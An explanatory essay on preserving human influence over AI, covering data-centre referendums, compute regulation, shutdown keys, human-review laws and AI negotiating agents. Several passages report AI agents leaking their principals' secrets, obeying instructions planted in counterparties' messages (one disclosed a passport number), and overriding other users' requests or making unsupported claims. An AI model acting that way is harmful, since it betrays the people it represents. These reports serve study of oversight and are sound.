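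Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists ballots on bans, limits on electricity use, zoning changes and agreements with developers, as well as purely advisory questions. In Mandan, North Dakota, residents will vote on 15 December on banning data centres that would draw 25 megawatts or more. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 44 times that much power. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a referendum on up to $50 billion in bonds for data centre equipment, but the question covered only the financing, not whether the company could build.

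These votes matter for keeping human decision power because they don't depend on anyone's job. A retired or unemployed resident's vote against a site counts as much as an electrician's.

The refusal only covers one place, though. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre. The developer went ahead with plans for the same land, outside the city limits. A company can also look for a friendlier town. Suppose it approaches 100 towns and each has only a 2 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one says yes is

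1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The true odds are probably better for companies, because towns tend to hold these votes where residents already object. National governments can avoid local voters. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for AI data centres.

A town can deny permits, or sue if a company ignores the denial, but the data centre may already be running by the time anyone acts. In spring 2025, environmental lawyers counted 35 gas turbines without air permits at xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The county issued permits for 15 of them that July.

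*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters were mostly angry about utility costs and pollution. A company could meet those complaints with cheaper electricity and cleaner generators. Residents would benefit, but they would still have no influence over whether the AI in the data centers replaced their jobs or advised their government. Towns could ask for more if they bargained together, as workers do in a union, but so far each has mostly acted alone.

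### Regulating compute like electricity

Most American electricity companies need a state commission's approval for their prices and can't refuse a customer without good reason. A compute commission could regulate cloud companies the same way. It might stop Amazon or Google from cutting off a rival, or from keeping the best chips for their own AI. Cloud customers in the EU already have a weaker protection. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required providers to help them move to a competitor.

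In some American states, voters elect the electricity commissioners. Georgians replaced two of their five commissioners in November 2025 after a campaign about rising bills and data centres. Six weeks later, before the winners took office, the old commission approved almost 10 gigawatts of new power supply, mostly for data centres.

If a company disobeys, a commission can fine it, cancel a price rise or ask a court to enforce its orders. But the commission relies on the company for most of what it knows about costs, so it may approve whatever the company proposes. It can also become corrupt. In 2021 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who then became the state's chief utility regulator and acted in the company's interests.

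Even an honest commission would control only the price of computing power and access to it. An insurer that had replaced its staff with AI would get computing power on fair terms, but its former staff would gain nothing except perhaps cheaper AI at home.

### Joint international ownership

Several countries could own a large AI data centre together, and Sastry and colleagues include a joint "megaproject" among their policy options. Joint ownership might reduce the pressure to race, because a country that shares in the results has less to fear from falling behind.

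Europe already has public control of computing power on a small scale. EuroHPC, an EU partnership, paid for half of the JUPITER supercomputer. The EU holds half the votes on its governing board, and the participating countries share the rest. Citizens influence the board's supercomputer purchases only indirectly. German voters, for example, elect a parliament, which supports a government, which sends a representative to the board.

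The country where the computers are located has the most control over them, whatever the contract says. In the 1970s Iran paid for an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company in France. After the Iranian revolution the two governments quarreled, and France refused to deliver Iran's share of the uranium. Partners in an AI project could spread the chips over several countries so that no host could seize them all, but training a model across distant sites is slower and harder.

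### Why training thresholds are weakening

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. A model below 10²⁶ is exempt from the duties that California attaches to each new frontier model, though its developer still has duties if it has trained a model above that threshold. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers leading models.

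The disclosure also makes secret training look easier. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, and training might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Those chips would make up 0.2 percent of the compute that existed in January 2026. The site would draw around 45 megawatts, which is ordinary for a large data centre.

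Forum user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the news was bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, but not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, a more powerful model, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could match it with a third as many. If those guesses are right, one round of improvements would bring a model like Fable down to the 10²⁶ threshold, and a second would bring it well below.

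Lawmakers can lower a threshold as methods improve, but a lower threshold also covers more small companies and universities, whose models may be harmless. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring the model itself and setting limits based on how well it predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but warn that developers could game them. They suggest that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and might stay under the limit. Kaplan is willing to work on shared limits but points out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

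Public control is easier in one respect when training takes less compute, because public machines can then do it. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer could already do 10²⁶ operations in about four months if it did nothing else, which is enough to train a model on the scale of many of 2026's Claude models. But Europe would also need Anthropic's methods, and the experiments to find those take a great deal of compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

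### Limits on the compute that runs AI

Controlling the compute used to run AI would be a better way to preserve human influence than controlling the compute used to train it. A company can train a model once and copy it for almost nothing, but each copy needs chips for as long as it works. Replacing a million workers therefore takes a large, continuous supply of compute. Sastry and colleagues note that running a model for all its users usually takes many times more compute than training it.

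Suppose a law let each company run AI on no more than 100,000 H100s' worth of chips, and each H100 did the work of ten people. A company could then replace a million workers. But the same amount of compute could do more work over time. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that growth in the capacity to run AI agents with 2.6-fold growth in compute, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. After three years at that rate, a company could replace more than five million workers under the same limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or base it on the amount of work done instead of the number of chips.

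Companies could also split their work between subsidiaries or rent from several clouds. Preventing this would require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report large users to a regulator. The rule would still miss small users, because one copy of a model needs few chips and people can shrink models to run on cheaper machines. This is a serious weakness against a criminal who wants one dangerous answer, but it matters less for keeping a company from running much of an economy, which would take more than a handful of hidden chips.

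A limit on compute in data centres wouldn't stop a government from using police drones that each carry their own chip and a small model. With such drones, it could automate much of its police force without using a large data centre.

The threat to switch chips off also has to be believable. Once a hospital depends on AI to schedule operations and order drugs, a government can't shut down the data centre running it without hurting patients. Regulators would need to be able to stop one company's work while leaving the hospital's running, and the hospital would need staff who could manage without AI for a few days. Otherwise the AI company could ignore a shutdown order, knowing that the government would be afraid to enforce it.

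### Who would hold the switch

Anyone who can deny compute to a reckless company can also deny it to a newspaper or an opposition party. Sastry and colleagues count concentration of power among the main dangers of governing compute. A government may also use this control for its own ends. The United States restricted chip sales to China on grounds of national security. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license some of those sales if Nvidia and AMD gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. American voters had no direct say in either decision.

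Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of compute from controls, which would let a local newspaper or campaign group use AI without asking permission. They also recommend advance controls only for risks that justify them, with regular reviews and legal safeguards. Even under these rules, an opposition party could still have only a few hundred chips while the government has millions.

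Another safeguard would be to let a data centre shut down a customer only when several independent bodies agree. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, already has a similar rule for the master key that secures the address system. At each of its two sites, seven people from around the world hold access cards for the equipment, and at least three of them must attend before anyone can use the key.

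Suppose a president wants to cut off a critic, and each keyholder has a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure. With one keyholder, the president succeeds 20 percent of the time. If three of five must agree and they decide independently, the chance falls to about 6 percent. If the president appoints all five and they give in together, the chance returns to 20 percent. Requiring all five independent holders to agree would cut it to 0.03 percent, but justified emergency shutdowns would fail more often. If each holder is unreachable 10 percent of the time, such a shutdown would fail 41 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent under the three-of-five rule.

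Keys also need hardware that enforces them. Chipmakers could build chips that stop working without regular permission, but Nvidia argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. A ruler with soldiers at the data centre might force engineers to bypass the locks, though that would take time and other people would notice.

A citizens' assembly could hold one of the keys. Its members are ordinary people chosen by lot, so a president can't easily pack it with supporters. They could decide, for example, what share of a public computer should go to medicine, or whether the police may use it. They would depend on experts to explain the choices, so they should be able to choose which experts to call.

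Citizens' assemblies have varied widely in influence. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, the government called a referendum, and voters approved the change the following year. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The French members could only complain, whereas an assembly whose key was needed to start a public computer could keep it off until the government kept its promise.

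## Laws that require a human to decide

The EU and California already require a person to be involved in certain decisions. But experiments and usage data suggest that people who approve a machine's recommendations one after another seldom stop the bad ones. A law that requires only a signature therefore gives people formal authority but little real authority. Such laws are more promising when they cover fewer decisions and give the reviewer time, independent information and the freedom to refuse.

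### Approval, supervision and appeal

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to assess disability claims. The law could require an official to approve each decision before it takes effect. It could let the AI decide while an official watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong. Or it could let the AI decide alone but give rejected applicants the right to have a person review their claim.

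Approval can stop a mistake before it hurts anyone, but it takes the most staff time. Supervision takes less and may catch a fault that affects thousands of cases. Appeals take staff time only when someone objects, so they miss people who are too ill or poorly informed to complain. In 2023, private Medicare plans, which insure older Americans, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment. According to the health research group KFF, patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed their decisions in 82 percent of those appeals. People probably appeal when their case is strong, but many who didn't appeal might have won too.

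Only the appeal gives claimants a power they can use themselves. Approval and supervision give power to an agency employee, and claimants benefit only if that employee is willing to act for them.

### Europe's two rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a bank that refuses a loan by computer. The bank may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the customer explicitly consents or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the customer can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result, which amounts to a right of appeal.

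A company might try to escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". European regulators reject such token gestures in their guidance and call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this standard to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which lenders rely heavily, even if a lender formally makes the final decision.

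Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, also covers decisions that people make with a machine's advice. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

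Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires people to supervise high-risk AI systems. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum time for reviewing one. For systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this double check if they consider it disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

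Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own safety rules. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit and law enforcement among the uses covered from 2027. Once the rules apply, national authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

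The Act also lets a developer decide that its system isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, as long as it doesn't profile people. The developer has to document its reasoning, but if the developer is wrong and nobody checks, the system's users lose the safeguards against over-reliance in a situation where they might over-rely on it.

### California's rule for health insurers

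A California law, SB 1120, has required a human to make one kind of health insurance decision since January 2025. An insurer's software may not deny, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional has to make that judgement and consider the patient's own history. State insurance regulators enforce the law.

The weak point of requiring a doctor to decide is how long the doctor spends on each case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A fairly simple program had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and that patients had already received the care. California's law should make this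 riskier for an insurer, since nobody can consider a medical history in a second, but it sets no minimum review time.

### Laws against AI owners and officeholders

Other laws keep AI out of certain roles. Idaho has denied AI legal personhood since 2022, and a 2024 Utah law prohibits government bodies from recognising AI as a person. Only a legal person can own property in its own name, so these laws prevent an AI system from owning a house or a bank account. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would explicitly bar AI from owning property and from serving as a company director. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, already requires every director to be human.

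Such laws burden hardly any businesses today, because almost none need their software to be a legal person. They also help people keep the income that AI generates, as Davidson expects.

Laws that require a human to decide do much more to keep humans in office than to keep them in control. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot make all his decisions. Officials objected to a chatbot as a candidate, but Miller was a qualified voter and could run. He lost, but if he had won, the chatbot would have run the city under a human mayor. A company's directors could also hand their decisions to a chatbot, with much less publicity. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that, in some American states, a person could set up a company, write its rules so that software controls it, and then resign, leaving it with no human members. Other scholars doubt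 that courts would accept this.

### What reviewers can do in a day

If a person needs three minutes to check a decision, 10,000 decisions take 500 hours. That is a day's work for about 63 people working eight hours each. If AI lets the agency make 100 times as many decisions and it hires nobody, each decision gets

(63 × 8 × 3,600) / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.8 seconds

Keeping three minutes per decision would take 6,250 reviewers. The agency could also keep its 63 reviewers and use them differently. In the invented example below, 2 percent of the million decisions are wrong, or 20,000 a day. A reviewer with three minutes spots 80 percent of mistakes, and one with 1.8 seconds spots 5 percent.

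| How the 63 reviewers spend the day | Mistakes they correct |
|---|---|
| They glance at all million decisions | 1,000 |
| They check 10,000 decisions chosen at random | 160 |
| They hear appeals, which a tenth of the wronged claimants make | 1,600 |

Appeals correct the most cases here, and reviewers would still have time for about 8,000 unfounded complaints. The random check corrects the fewest cases directly, but it would measure the error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. If most of the mistakes came from one faulty rule, fixing that rule would help far more people than all the appeals. An agency with few staff would do well to combine random checks with appeals. A law that requires a signature for every decision would push the agency's reviewers towards only glancing at each case.

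### Experiments on people who check machines

In a 1999 study of automation bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a flight simulation, some with a computer to alert them and some without. When the computer failed to alert students to an event, they noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments. When the computer gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

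Experts are also susceptible to wrong advice from AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only 20 percent when they were wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

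Reviewers may also fail to stop unfair decisions. The European Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, and reported in 2025 that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, a small to moderate effect. Adding AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI, but adding people made the AI's results worse when the AI was better. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks such as writing showed signs of a gain.

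A human reviewer can make an AI system's decisions worse. Suppose the AI gets 10 yes-or-no decisions in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer working alone gets 100 wrong. If she overrules the AI every time she disagrees, the final decisions will contain her 100 errors instead of the AI's 10. She improves on the AI only if she can tell which of their disagreements she is right about.

The experiments used older AI, and today's systems are much better at many tasks, which weakens the case for human approval as a way to reduce errors. A mandate can still be worth having because people want to be able to change a decision, or because they don't trust whoever controls the AI. Supporters who want a mandate for these reasons should say so and accept that some decisions will be worse.

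In a 2022 article, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. He concluded that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms seem legitimate. Officials and vendors can shift the blame to the human overseer.

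Green would make an agency show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in tests. The public could then reject the proposal. This would put the burden on the agency instead of on a tired clerk, but it needs an outside body that can refuse permission, because otherwise an agency eager to cut costs would be judging its own evidence.

### How people approve AI agents

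Programmers now face a problem like Green's every day. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably safe.

The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, without telling them what it was measuring. One request in each session contained a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw it early refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

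An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had let through. It missed only six that the testers stopped. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, so the human approval would have added about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells this product and benefits when its agents can work without interruption. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, and someone guarding her company's customer records might read more carefully. But among real users, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands.

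People rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for a whole task, which was very different from how they responded to individual commands. A plan comes up less often than a command, and it concerns something the user cares about and understands. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, and this comparison isn't an experiment that could rule that out. Even so, the difference is a good reason for lawmakers to require human approval of an agency's rules and budget before they require it for every case.

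Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. This may protect users better from accidents, but the company now writes most of the rules about what counts as dangerous. Users can still add prohibitions, interrupt the agent or go back to approving commands by hand. Experienced users had already moved from approval to supervision by choice. An earlier Anthropic study, described in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, found that they approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often.

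### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

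The US military had used the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, according to the title of the EconoTimes report. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by 26 November.

The fullest account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unpublished inquiry, and is summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Military databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, expected the software to flag outdated records,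 though it is unclear why. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, other officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they put down to a common kind of human error in war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared old and new satellite images.

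These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their service or a supplier. The accounts differ over how much to blame the software, but they agree that the records were out of date. A reviewer who sees only the outdated record the software used will probably approve the same mistake. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

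Most of the people whose job was to ask such questions had gone. Bowman and Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that Central Command had one staff member working on preventing civilian casualties, and Torpey writes that it once had ten. None of the military's specialists in civilian harm reviewed the school before the attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners can prepare targets in advance and work in parallel, so the average doesn't measure how long they spent on each target, but Bloomberg's sources said the pace reduced the time for further checks.

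The EU's AI Act wouldn't have applied even to a European army, because it exempts AI used only for military purposes. If the press accounts are right, requiring one more signature would have changed little, but a law that required a recent image of every target and a specialist with the power to remove targets from the list might have saved the school. After the strike, Palantir added software that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and a person familiar with the software told Bloomberg that it had already found some.

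### When a reviewer can say no

Review time is the easiest condition to write into law. Without a limit on their caseload, reviewers have less time for each decision as the AI gets faster. A mandate could cap the number of decisions a reviewer may approve in a day, much as aviation rules limit pilots' hours. A cap of 160 would allow an average of three minutes per decision in an eight-hour day.

A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system she is checking. This could be a phone call to the claimant in a disability case, or a new photograph of a military target. Writing down her own view before she sees the recommendation helps, though it takes longer.

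Skill is harder to protect, because people lose it by relying on the machine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths that can become cancer in 28 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop. If skills do fade this quickly, reviewers need regular practice at deciding cases without AI.

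The right to refuse means little if using it damages a career. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, listed lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons. In the United States, the news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted its staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of an algorithm's prediction. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide and didn't decide coverage. Staff with such a target can overrule the algorithm only occasionally.

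Regulators could test whether reviewers have real authority. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A regulator could similarly insert bad recommendations into a benefits agency's queue and publish the share that officials caught. It would also have to check that the officials weren't refusing everything. An agency whose reviewers caught only 5 percent of the bad recommendations would have to slow down or stop saying that humans make its decisions.

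### What a mandate costs and who avoids it

If a reviewer costs her employer $40 an hour, a three-minute check costs $2. That is little next to the cost of a mortgage, but it multiplies the cost of a decision that the AI makes for two cents by about 100. At a million decisions a day and 250 working days a year, the checks would cost $500 million a year. Some decisions can't wait for a reviewer at all, such as whether to block a suspicious card payment while the customer stands at the till.

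Laws that require a human to decide are most likely to last where decisions are few and each matters a great deal, as with prison sentences, removing children from their parents, dismissals and large public contracts. For minor, frequent decisions, supervision and a quick appeal would preserve more human influence for the same money.

Competition puts less pressure on companies to drop human approval when every company in a market has to obey the same rule. A Californian insurer can't lose customers to a rival that lets software refuse care, because the rival would be breaking the law. The AI Act likewise covers foreign developers who sell in Europe. A company that exports to countries without a mandate, or an army that faces an enemy without one, has no such protection. The gain from dropping approval can also be large. Anthropic found that business customers who adopted its automatic mode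 completed about 25 percent more pieces of code, though this may be partly because keen users adopted it first.

Governments have already begun to delay or loosen these requirements. The European Parliament's timeline partly attributes the delay of the AI Act's Article 14 to missing technical standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the delay's supporters also cited the need to protect Europe's competitiveness, and considers the changes mostly cosmetic. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that lets companies fully automate most significant decisions if people can contest them afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR's Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

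These changes move from requiring human approval towards allowing appeals, which is reasonable when there are too many decisions for people to review properly. The exemptions for armies and police are harder to justify on those grounds, and they show that a government can exempt itself from a mandate it writes.

A strict mandate would also create jobs that an institution can't do without. If the law guaranteed three minutes for each of the benefits agency's million daily decisions, its 6,250 reviewers could halt the agency by walking out, as the telephone operators once halted the exchanges. Unlike the operators, they would be necessary only because the law required them, so the agency would have a strong reason to ask for a change in the law. The reviewers would need allies among voters to prevent it.

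## AI representatives that act for each person

Each person could have an AI system that represents them. The reviewer who checks a benefits claim works for the agency, but the claimant's own AI could deal with the agency for her, at the agency's speed. It could also bargain over her rent, invest her savings, read every bill before parliament and argue her side. Kulveit and colleagues list such AI delegates among their partial remedies, and in 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed software agents that would vote on laws for each citizen. These delegates could let people keep their influence without slowing institutions down. AI agents can already negotiate competently, but many reveal their principal's secrets, and even a perfect agent can't get much for someone who has little to bargain with.

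### A tenant's AI and a landlord's AI

Suppose a tenant's lease is ending and her landlord wants $1,700 a month. She tells her AI to accept anything up to $1,600, ask her about offers above that up to $1,650, and refuse anything higher. The landlord's AI would accept as little as $1,550, because an empty flat earns nothing. Her AI, if careful, would mention the broken boiler and the rents of similar flats, keep her limit private, and agree on perhaps $1,580.

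Her wishes can get lost before the bargaining starts, because a short conversation may not reveal that she would gladly pay $1,650 a month to a landlord who fixed the boiler. Her agent may then disclose her limit, and a shrewd opponent would offer exactly $1,650, which is $840 a year more than the $1,580 lease she could have had. The agent may also obey an instruction hidden in the landlord's message. If it asks her to approve the deal, she may agree without reading it, and she would see no sign afterwards that she could have paid less.

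In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested AI agents on 1,435 negotiations with landlords, insurers, hospitals and private sellers. A simulated principal gave each agent a limit, a range in which it had to ask first, and some private facts. The opponent followed a script and exploited anything the agent revealed. An agent succeeded only if it kept its duties of loyalty, obedience and confidentiality, and either reached a deal within its instructions or walked away when no such deal existed.

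A simple rule-following program succeeded 92 percent of the time, while the 17 language models succeeded 6 to 75 percent of the time. In 48 percent of the agreements they reached, the models broke at least one duty. Most models were better at respecting the principal's limit than at keeping it secret, and they disclosed it in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit cut the rule-following program's gains from 70 percent of what was achievable to zero. When the models received planted instructions, they obeyed them in 5 to 57 percent of cases. One model handed over a passport number and home address because a message claimed that a compliance check required them.

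These rates probably overstate the danger from the best current agents. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, mostly with their reasoning switched off, and today's AI negotiators often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. But Liu tried to fix the problem in one model and found it hard. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. Another set of instructions reduced the breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent.

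### Whether people notice a weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded the belongings of Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each volunteer's agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

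Anthropic ran four copies of the market, but only one determined who actually got what. In two copies, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

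People with the weaker model hardly seemed to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant perfectly fair, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic showed them the results side by side, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Some of them may well have sensed a difference, but in a group this small, about 20 would have had to choose Opus to rule out luck. Outside an experiment, people don't see the deal a better agent would have made.

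Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a second experiment, in which AI agents traded books for employees in six offices. Each participant ranked ten books, and each agent predicted its owner's ranking after a five-minute chat. The agents ordered 61 percent of the pairs of books correctly, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

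Institutions would probably have better agents than individuals, even if each agent cost the same for everyone. If the best agent costs $200 a month, a landlord with 200 flats pays $1 per flat, while a tenant pays $200 to save perhaps $70.

### Advising or deciding

People may also get worse results by staying involved. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game an AI adviser suggested offers, in another a coach commented on the player's own offers, and in the third a delegate could trade on the player's behalf. All three used the same model. Players liked the adviser best (44 percent, against 19 percent for the delegate), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. With the adviser and the coach, players often changed or ignored good suggestions. Players who weren't using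 AI also gained 21.6 percent more when others used delegates, because the delegates made better offers.

The game suited delegation because the experimenters had fixed what each chip was worth to each player, so the AI couldn't misunderstand what anyone wanted. A tenant negotiating a lease, by contrast, often works out what she wants while she is bargaining. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the AI act but giving its user some time to veto the result. That would work well for a lease, which can wait a day, but badly for a share trade, because the price could change in the meantime.

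### AI mediators for groups

An AI system can also serve a whole group. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts many group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and shows the group the ones it expects to have the broadest support. Members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

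In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, and groups ended up less divided. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly. Sara Fish and colleagues (2023) had a language model produce five statements meant to cover the range of opinion in a population instead of a single compromise. Of 100 people asked, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented.

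This is good evidence that AI can help people express a shared view, but nobody is obliged to act on that view. The French climate assembly agreed on proposals, and the president dropped some of them. A mediator would give people more decision power if it served an assembly that could withhold something, such as a key to a public computer. The members should then be able to propose their own drafts, because several statements may be about equally acceptable and the mediator's developer could influence which one the group sees.

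For some group decisions, one shared agent may work better than one for each person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks for simulated users who shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent. Some agents stalled, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Appointing a leader helped when they shared a budget. A shared agent avoids some of these conflicts, but it acts for several people and must sometimes decide whose wishes to set aside.

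### Who else the representative serves

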